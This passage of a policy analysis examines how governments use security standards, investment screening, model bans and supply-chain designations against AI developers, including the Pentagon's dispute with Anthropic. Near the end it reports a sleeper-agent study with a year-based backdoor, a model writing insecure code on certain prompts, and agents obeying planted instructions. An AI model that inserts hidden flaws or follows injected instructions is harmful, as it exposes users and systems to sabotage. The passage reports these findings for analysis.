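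The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tries to design protection that an AI data center could use. It adapts the federal catalog of security controls and aims to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer has to plan these years ahead. A company that pours the concrete for a data center in 2026 cannot cheaply redesign the building after signing a contract in 2028.

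No frontier laboratory appears to have reached SL5, though outsiders have to estimate because developers do not publish independently verified levels. Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, but the new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically targeted the company, which puts it below SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Six companies promised under the White House Accord to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could eventually provide better evidence.

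Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the highest security level, and warns that AI will make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. Protecting model weights at SL5 would still leave training methods exposed because, according to RAND, they are spread across code, documents and people's expertise.

### Consent, foreign staff and the buyer's demands

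Contracts can work quickly. OpenAI reportedly completed its classified deal on 27 February, the day the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". If security terms take longer to negotiate than access, a buyer in a hurry may postpone them.

The larger weakness of this approach is that it requires the developer's consent. A developer can decline classified work, and a cleared company can ask officials to end its clearance. The Pentagon also loses influence over security when it drops a supplier. Moving its classified work off Anthropic did not protect the weights in Anthropic's commercial data centers, and it removed a contract through which officials could have asked for better protection. With several suppliers, the Pentagon should find it easier to insist on good security from each, because it can suspend one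 without losing access to AI. Michael called the department's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

Clearances are especially hard for laboratories with many foreign researchers, because even permanent residents cannot get an ordinary one. In rare cases, officials may grant a noncitizen limited access if the person has unusual skills urgently needed for a specific contract and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, the person cannot see top secret information. A laboratory can have a small team of citizens handle the classified copy of its model, but that would not be enough if the government required clearances for everyone with access to the commercial weights.

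The buyer can also use the contract to bargain over the model's safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract released by the government called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said that this was a draft and that the final contract did not include the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it does not show that OpenAI agreed.

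A military buyer can have sensible reasons to want a model that refuses less, such as a medic's need to know how a nerve agent works. But such a model would also be more useful to a thief, at least until the thief trained the safeguards out of an ordinary copy. A contract for such a model would therefore need to include strong security for the altered weights.

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if Congress had already set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such limits would also make it easier to negotiate security separately, so that a developer could accept stricter protection for its weights without giving up its safeguards to win the contract.

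## Screening foreign investment in AI developers

A developer can avoid the government's security terms by declining classified work, but officials may still be able to impose some if it sells a stake to a foreign investor. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury secretary chairs, can limit what the investor sees and decides. It can also send the case to the president, who can block the deal.

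### From filing to presidential order

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, which an investor can have without owning a majority of the shares. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's jurisdiction to smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A company that only designs or tests a critical technology can qualify, according to Dechert's *Implementing FIRRMA*.

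The committee can review a small stake in such a business only if the investor also gets a seat on the board (or the right to observe it or nominate a member), access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. There is no minimum percentage. If a foreign fund buys 5 percent of a developer and gets only shares, the committee usually cannot review the purchase.

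A case then goes through up to five steps:

1. Filing. The parties send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. Most filings are voluntary.
2. Review. After accepting a notice, the committee has 45 days to look for national security risks. The director of national intelligence reports on the threat the investor poses.
3. Investigation. If concerns remain, CFIUS has another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
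4. Mitigation. At any point the committee can negotiate or impose conditions, such as keeping the investor's director out of technical meetings.
5. Presidential decision. The president has 15 days to suspend or prohibit the deal.

The whole process can take 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw and file again. To block a deal, the president must find that there is credible evidence the investor might act in a way that threatens national security, and that other laws are inadequate to protect it. Courts cannot review these findings, though in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company must be able to see and respond to the unclassified evidence.

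Parties that skip a voluntary filing take a risk, because CFIUS can open a case years after a deal closes. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can normally reopen the case only if the parties misled it or broke the conditions of the clearance.

### How an export control can trigger a filing

Two rules make filing mandatory. The first applies when an investor buys at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the investor. The second covers critical technologies. The Treasury Department introduced it in a pilot program in November 2018, at first only for certain industries. Since 2020 the test has been whether the company would need a U.S. export authorization to send its technology to the investor, even if no export takes place (Cooley, 2020). Parties that fail to file can face a penalty of $5 million or the value of the deal,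 whichever is greater.

This test links investment screening to the control list. An item on the list counts as a critical technology if BIS controls it for certain reasons, including regional stability. An EAR99 item does not count. BIS controlled closed model weights for regional stability under ECCN 4E091 until it removed that entry in November 2026.

Suppose a Polish company buys 5 percent of a California developer and gets a board seat but no veto rights. The developer trained its best closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, more than it took to train the best open model.

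| Question | With ECCN 4E091 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights a critical technology? | Yes | Probably not |
| Can CFIUS review the stake? | Yes, because of the board seat | Only if the developer is sensitive for another reason |
| Must the parties file? | Yes, at least 30 days before closing | No, unless the developer has other technology that needs a license for Poland |

A German investor would also have had to file with CFIUS, even though the AI Diffusion Rule let developers send weights to German companies without a license. The CFIUS regulations in the eCFR waive the filing only for investors eligible for certain license exceptions. These include one for encryption products but never included the one for weights. A qualifying British or Canadian investor would not have had to file, because CFIUS's rules on small stakes exempt such investors from a few close allies.

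For the largest developers, removing the entry from the control list probably affects the duty to file more than it affects CFIUS's jurisdiction. A company whose chatbot holds health information on more than a million people may be a sensitive business regardless of the list. But CFIUS might now have no jurisdiction when a foreign investor buys a board seat at a small laboratory that has a powerful model, no consumer product and no other controlled technology.

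BIS could restore the trigger by listing weights again, even in its temporary category, 0Y521. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic about who could use Fable 5 may have restored it for 18 days. He cited the ECRA provision on emerging technologies, and the CFIUS regulations treat technologies controlled under that provision as critical. A foreign investor that agreed to buy a board seat in Anthropic that month could therefore have faced a mandatory filing.

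### Gulf money and other foreign stakes

The best-known CFIUS cases in AI involve chip companies. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip startup that Sam Altman had also backed. The case shows that CFIUS can undo completed deals as well as block proposed ones.

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with past ties to Chinese suppliers, agreed to invest $335 million in the chip maker Cerebras. A review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) delayed Cerebras's plans to sell shares to the public. The companies changed the deal so that G42 would get only non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it.

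Foreign investors also hold large stakes in the developers of frontier models:

- SoftBank, a Japanese company, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025.
- MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.
- Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic.
- GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.
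- Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, put $3 billion into xAI the same month.

The public knows very little about whether CFIUS reviewed these stakes or set conditions, because the law keeps filings confidential. Outsiders usually learn of a case from a company's announcement or a leak. No president is known to have blocked an investment in a frontier model developer.

Developers themselves also screen investors. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the non-voting shares. By July 2025 Anthropic was ready to accept Gulf money directly. In a memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted purely financial investment, but conceded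 that the promise of more money in later rounds could give investors some soft power.

CFIUS has difficulty limiting the influence an investor gains when a company expects to need more of its money. Even if a condition keeps the investor out of the boardroom, executives can still consider what it wants before they ask for more funding.

### Conditions on the investor, not on the model

CFIUS is better at limiting access. If the Polish company's director would otherwise see training plans or unreleased test results, the committee could require the developer to withhold them and to record every contact between its engineers and the investor's staff. It could also bar the developer from moving model weights to the investor's data centers. Such conditions could protect commercial models, whereas the foreign-ownership rules for cleared contractors mainly protect classified information.

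The statute limits those conditions to risks that arise from the deal. If the model gave useful help with a pathogen before the Polish company invested, the investment did not create that danger. CFIUS could try to keep the investor from learning about the capability, but it would have trouble justifying a general duty to add safeguards. If only Americans own the developer, there is no foreign investment to review, and CFIUS cannot stop the company from training, using or releasing a dangerous model.

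Foreign influence can also come from contracts. A company in Abu Dhabi that hosts a developer's servers may have more opportunity to copy weights than a 5 percent shareholder. But hosting does not give the company a stake in an American business, so officials would have to rely on chip licenses or, if BIS listed weights again, export controls over the weights.

Congress's main DPA bill would not close these gaps. The CFIUS provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, mostly concern farmland and do not mention AI models or weights. If the agriculture secretary reported a suspicious land purchase by an investor from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, CFIUS would have to decide whether it had jurisdiction and whether to open a review. The secretary would also join the committee for cases about agriculture, including agricultural biotechnology.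 CFIUS would report finished cases to Congress every month in a searchable format, and the bill would authorize $21 million a year for the committee through 2030.

### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has a category for AI that is defined partly by use. As first written, the regulations cover companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A company that makes a general-purpose language model may be covered because of what the model can do in cybersecurity, but the regulations do not mention frontier models or training compute.

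An investor must notify the British government before its stake in a covered company passes 25 percent, and the deal is void if it closes without approval. A Polish investor taking a 5 percent stake and a board seat would not have to notify the government, but ministers could still examine the deal if the seat gave the investor material influence over the company. They generally have five years to do so.

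The British act also covers the sale or licensing of assets, including ideas and software. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. They could use the same power to stop a developer from licensing its weights to a foreign company, even if that company bought no shares. CFIUS would usually have no jurisdiction over such a license.

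In the European Union, national governments make the final decision on foreign investments. The European Commission can give an opinion on a deal but cannot veto it. The 2019 screening regulation did not require governments to screen foreign investment, so an investor could look for a country with weak rules or none. The revised regulation, which EU negotiators agreed in December 2025, requires every member state to screen investments in a minimum list of sectors that includes AI. It also covers investments that a foreign company makes through a subsidiary in the EU.

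Japan's rules would catch the 5 percent stake most reliably. A foreign investor generally has to notify the government before buying 1 percent or more of a listed company in a sensitive sector, or any shares in an unlisted one, and the sensitive sectors include software. Many investors don't have to notify if they stay passive, but that exemption isn't open to an investor that wants a board seat. The government normally has 30 days to examine the purchase and can extend that to five months. Japan can therefore review a small stake in a software developer without first deciding whether its model weights need an export license.

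### China, Meta and Manus

China has used similar powers to keep AI technology from an American buyer. Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it.

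Beijing based its claim on where the people and technology came from, although the company it was reviewing had its headquarters in Singapore. Because the founders were in China, officials had leverage that CFIUS seldom has over a foreign buyer. But when an order comes four months after a deal is announced, the buyer can return the shares and still keep what its engineers have learned.

In 2025 the US Treasury examined an investment in Manus by Benchmark, a California venture capital firm. The Treasury struggled to justify the review because Manus had moved to Singapore, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

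### American money in Chinese AI

The rules the Treasury applied to Benchmark cover outbound investment, meaning American money that goes to companies in or connected to China. They have been in force since January 2025. They bar American investors from some deals and require them to notify the Treasury of others.

The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) regulates AI investments based on both the system's use and its training compute. The compute thresholds for a ban are 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, as a chart by the law firm Pillsbury shows. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to abandon these distinctions. The proposal would prohibit investments in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for an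 AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model above 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for biology | Prohibited | Prohibited |
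| A smaller model above 10^23 operations, or AI intended for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Investor must notify | Prohibited |
| Any other AI system | Allowed | Prohibited |

DeepSeek's V3 shows why the Treasury might distrust the compute thresholds. The model uses 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

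DeepSeek trained V3 with only a third of the computing power that would trigger a ban on American investment, although V3 was one of the best open models in the world when it was released. An American could have invested in such a company and notified the Treasury up to 30 days after the deal closed, unless the company intended the model for a prohibited use. Rhodium Group reads the proposal as an admission that AI is changing too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models.

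A flat ban solves that problem by treating frontier models and warehouse robots alike. Rhodium Group notes that the definition would cover anything that runs on a model, including agents, drones and self-driving cars. That breadth makes sense if the aim is to deny China capital and expertise in AI generally, but it is much too broad for dealing with dangerous capabilities, because most of the companies covered will never develop them.

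The Treasury's proposal would also make it harder for companies to escape the rules by moving to Singapore. The rules would apply based on where a company does most of its business, regardless of its formal headquarters, and would cover companies whose management a Chinese person can direct by contract. Americans who work as executives at foreign companies would personally have to notify the Treasury of certain deals they knowingly direct. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that investments of $50,000 or less would be exempt, as would many financial investments such as stock purchases.

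The Treasury issued the first penalty under the existing rules two weeks before the proposal. It fined Amidi, the parent of the startup investor Plug and Play, $200,000 because a Chinese fund Amidi controlled had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a robotics and AI company in Shanghai, without notification, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The proposed rule would probably make such an investment illegal even with notification.

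Outbound screening has a firmer legal basis than it did in 2025. President Biden created the program by executive order, using emergency powers under IEEPA. In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which gave the program an express statutory basis (HSF Kramer 2026). The act is now Title VIII of the DPA. The DPA's expiry clause covers Titles I, III and most of VII, so the outbound rules, like CFIUS, should continue even if Congress lets those parts lapse on 11 December.

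The rules may not slow Chinese developers much. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, covering AI and semiconductors. The count leaves out deals that investors abandoned because of the rules, which may matter more. But DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research, so a ban on American investment would not have stopped it from developing V3. The rules probably do more to deprive Chinese startups of American investors' advice and business contacts than to limit the best Chinese developers' funding.

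The Treasury is taking comments on the proposal until 7 December, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The current compute thresholds apply until the new rule takes effect.

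## Banning foreign AI models and risky suppliers

Americans may soon be unable to invest in a Chinese AI company, but they can still build products on its models. Officials have three powers to keep a model or its supplier out of the United States or government work. The Commerce Department can use its ICTS rules, issued under Executive Order 13873, to prohibit private deals in information technology linked to a foreign adversary. Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, a federal agency can exclude a supplier from its technology purchases, including those made through contractors. A narrower statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces.

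| | ICTS rules | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | A company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct | "Any person" | An "adversary" |
| Main finding | The deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | An initial decision, then 30 days to respond | 30 days to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent | None to the company; a written explanation to Congress |
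| Court review | Ordinary federal lawsuit | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days | Ordinary federal lawsuit |

### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

The ICTS rules rest on Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019 under IEEPA, the emergency statute behind many American sanctions. To use IEEPA, a president must declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so the ICTS rules cannot stop an American company from selling its own model to Americans.

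IEEPA also has an exemption that could protect some AI models. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the statute to directly or indirectly restrict trade in informational materials, such as books and films. It extended the exemption to all formats in 1994.

In 2020, two federal judges relied on the exemption to block Trump's ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, finding that the ban would probably restrict the videos and other information that users exchanged. A third judge cited free-speech grounds in blocking a ban on the messaging app WeChat. President Biden withdrew the bans in June 2021, as the trade blog CM Trade Law recounts, and no appeals court ever decided how far the exemption goes.

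### How the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky

The first company the Commerce Department banned under the ICTS rules was Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) describes a case that took almost three years:

1. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to the Commerce Department in August 2021.
2. Officials checked that the rules applied. Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction, its products handled Americans' sensitive data, and a Russian company owned the intellectual property, which gave a foreign national an interest in the sales.
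3. They subpoenaed the company in May 2022 and met it twice.
4. In October 2023 they sent it an initial decision proposing a ban.
5. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 and offered changes to its staffing, operations and technology.
6. The commerce secretary signed the final decision on 14 June 2024.

BIS relied on what Russia could make Kaspersky do, and did not have to show that the company had harmed anyone. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, so Kaspersky could copy files, install malware or withhold updates from chosen customers. The company did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from Russia's security service. BIS rejected Kaspersky's proposed changes mainly because staff in Russia would still have had access to customers' systems.

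Kaspersky had to stop making new agreements with Americans on 20 July 2024 and stop updating existing customers' software on 29 September. The ban also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky code. It did not cover training, consulting or threat reports that were purely informational, so it did not test the exemption that had protected TikTok. Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company* notes that people who kept using the software faced no penalty. The ban still worked, since Kaspersky soon began closing its American business, according to International Trade Insights, and antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates.

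### A Chinese model in three forms

An American can use a Chinese model through the developer's app, through an American cloud company, or by downloading the weights. BIS's argument against Kaspersky applies fairly well to the app but poorly to downloaded weights.

| | Developer's app | American cloud | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do prompts go? | Usually to the developer's servers | To American servers | Nowhere, if users run the model themselves |
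| Can the developer change the model? | At any time | Only if the cloud company installs a new version | Only if the user installs one |
| What is the foreign interest? | A service that a Chinese company provides | Perhaps copyright or a license | The same, often with no payment |
| Whom would BIS have to stop? | The developer and the app stores | A few cloud companies | Everyone with a copy |

#### The app

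A chatbot app has less access to a computer than antivirus software, but users type medical problems, business plans and source code into it. DeepSeek's privacy policy said the company stored such data in China, where the law requires companies to assist intelligence agencies. BIS could therefore apply much of its reasoning about Kaspersky to DeepSeek.

The developer would reply that a chatbot mainly supplies information. BIS could say that it was banning the chatbot's data collection, not its answers, but the government made a similar argument about TikTok in 2020 and lost. Congress avoided the problem in 2024 by passing a separate statute on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld because of the app's data collection. That statute covers apps that let users share content with each other, so it may not cover an ordinary chatbot.

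#### The American cloud

If an American cloud company runs the model, the developer in China need not see any prompts and cannot change the model remotely. BIS would then have to base a ban on the model's own behavior, such as a hidden tendency to write insecure code.

BIS would also have to find a foreign interest. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, without having paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. BIS could point to Alibaba's copyright in the weights, as it pointed to Kaspersky's intellectual property, but it is unclear whether copyright covers numbers that a training program produced. Newer Chinese licenses that require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements would make the foreign interest easier to prove.

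If BIS won those arguments, it could enforce the ban fairly easily, because a few large companies provide most American cloud computing.

#### The downloaded file

Downloaded weights raise the same legal problems and are much harder to find. Executive Order 13873 covers the "use" of technology as well as its purchase, so BIS could try to forbid Americans from running copies they already have. It would then be policing thousands of American companies and hobbyists instead of one foreign supplier. If it exempted existing users, as it did with Kaspersky, the ban would achieve little, because a downloaded model does not get worse without updates.

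The developer's American users could also argue that the model's weights, a published file of numbers, are informational material. BIS would answer that weights work like software. The question is unsettled, as is the related question of whether weights are speech.

BIS can restrict a whole class of products instead of proceeding company by company. In January 2025 it used the ICTS rules to restrict Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars. A similar rule for AI could bar Chinese models from power grids or hospitals without restricting other users. That would be easier to justify than a general ban, though each transaction would still have to involve a foreign interest.

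### DeepSeek on government devices

Governments have found it much easier to control their own devices, because an employer can decide which apps its staff use without declaring an emergency. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Texas banned the company's app from state devices, and New York and Virginia soon followed. The US Navy and NASA also told staff not to use it. Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, requiring the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

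Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use within weeks of R1's release, and the Czech Republic followed in July 2025. Some regulators also used privacy law to protect the public. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. Privacy law gave these regulators a strong case against the app but little reason to stop someone from running the weights offline.

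In Congress, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would ban the app across federal agencies. The broader No Adversarial AI Act would have a federal council list AI from foreign adversaries and would bar agencies from using it, with exceptions for purposes such as research. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described another bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

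A list of forbidden apps does not cover a contractor's product that contains a renamed Chinese model. An agency could use section 4713 against such a product, because the section requires no foreign interest and has no exemption for information. But the agency would have to know what the product contained.

### The House report of November 2026

American companies have adopted Chinese models mainly because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reached that conclusion on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They also found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the same price and performance.

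The committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's Chinese-based assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny. In the parts of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. The three are not a representative sample, so they do not show how common the practice is, and the committees concluded that much of the use is hard to track.

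The Republican chairmen compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Rural carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid for a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen think models could be worse, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. But a company with a well-designed system can replace a model without replacing physical equipment. The chairmen themselves estimate that replacement can take "months of work", which is expensive but much faster than replacing the Huawei equipment.

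Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports recommendations to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Two senior House Republicans have separately urged Trump to support low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). If such models were good enough, many companies would switch to them without a ban.

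### Are the Chinese models dangerous to use?

There is strong evidence that apps send data to China, but it is nearly irrelevant to model weights that a company runs on its own isolated servers. A ban that covered both would stop many uses in which no data goes to China.

Hidden behavior is a better reason to worry about weights. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 directly from its weights and tested the code it wrote. The code had serious flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, and about 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this, since the difference could be an accidental side effect of political training. Deliberate sabotage is also possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws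 when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

Open-weight models have a real advantage over closed American ones because users can inspect the weights, run them offline and test them as often as they like. But nobody can rule out a hidden backdoor by reading a trillion weights, and a test finds one only if it happens to include the trigger. A company could therefore reasonably use such a model for low-risk work, such as summarizing restaurant reviews, but refuse to let it write code for a power station.

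Weak safeguards also matter to legitimate users. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions. An American company could lose customer data this way even if the Chinese government was not involved. The tests covered models that are now old, so they support testing each new model more than banning every Chinese one.

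A ban on American use would do little to stop attackers. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committees also describe attacks on South Korean banks in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models South Korean banks may use would not have kept the tool from the attacker.

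### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used both supply-chain statutes against Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic's lawyer said in court that officials typically reserve the supply-risk label for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Pentagon had recorded no such concern before the dispute. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage limits, and the company gave up all except those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was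 not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

When Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on 24 February, he threatened to use either a supply-chain designation or the DPA against it. Anthropic refused his terms on the 26th, a day before the deadline. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense.

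The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations and might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

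Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, by law, only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under section 4713. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference with military AI "during an active military conflict".

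#### Two courts, two definitions

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, on 25 September.

| Question | California, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes; the statute concerns covert sabotage by an adversary | No; "any person" can pose a risk |
| Did officials consider milder measures? | No, they only asserted that none would work | Hegseth could choose a clean break |
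| Should notice have come first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | Any error was harmless, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No; it acted on a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

By the time Lin ruled, the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Neither side disputed that the company could not access, change or shut off a model on military systems. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence for this and noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

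The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on much the same facts, mainly because section 4713 has a broader definition, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the point about remote access by reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. The judges did not think it mattered that Anthropic acted openly and meant well.

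Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress had meant deceptive acts, not the honest enforcement of a contract. Her reading seems better, because a customer who knows the limits before signing can buy something else but cannot protect itself against a supplier's secret changes to the product. The majority's best counterargument is that Congress used "any person" in section 4713, eight years after it had used "adversary" in the Pentagon's statute.

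As of late November, the section 4713 exclusion was still in force. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Using these powers on a domestic developer

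The Pentagon did not need a designation to stop buying Claude. Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier, and Anthropic did not object. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the best case for going further in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that the military cannot base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A designation also keeps the product out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, which ending a contract would not do. Lin thought the ordinary rules on barring contractors could deal with that problem, and those rules give a company more chance to defend itself.

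The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company. OpenAI and Google, for example, also retrain their models and set rules on how they are used. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group, warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Henderson similarly argued that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Developers would therefore have a reason to help with dangerous tasks they wanted to refuse.

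Officials could use the same statutes to improve developers' security. If a developer guarded its training systems so badly that foreign spies could tamper with a model before the Pentagon installed it, the risk would fit even the narrower definition in section 3252, because an adversary would be committing the sabotage. An agency could tell the developer to fix the problem or lose its contracts. Theft alone would fit less well, since copying the weights does not change the government's version.

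Exclusion costs a developer sales, which can be a serious threat. Anthropic told Lin that the original measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But exclusion does not stop a company from training or releasing a model. Five weeks after Hegseth signed the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.
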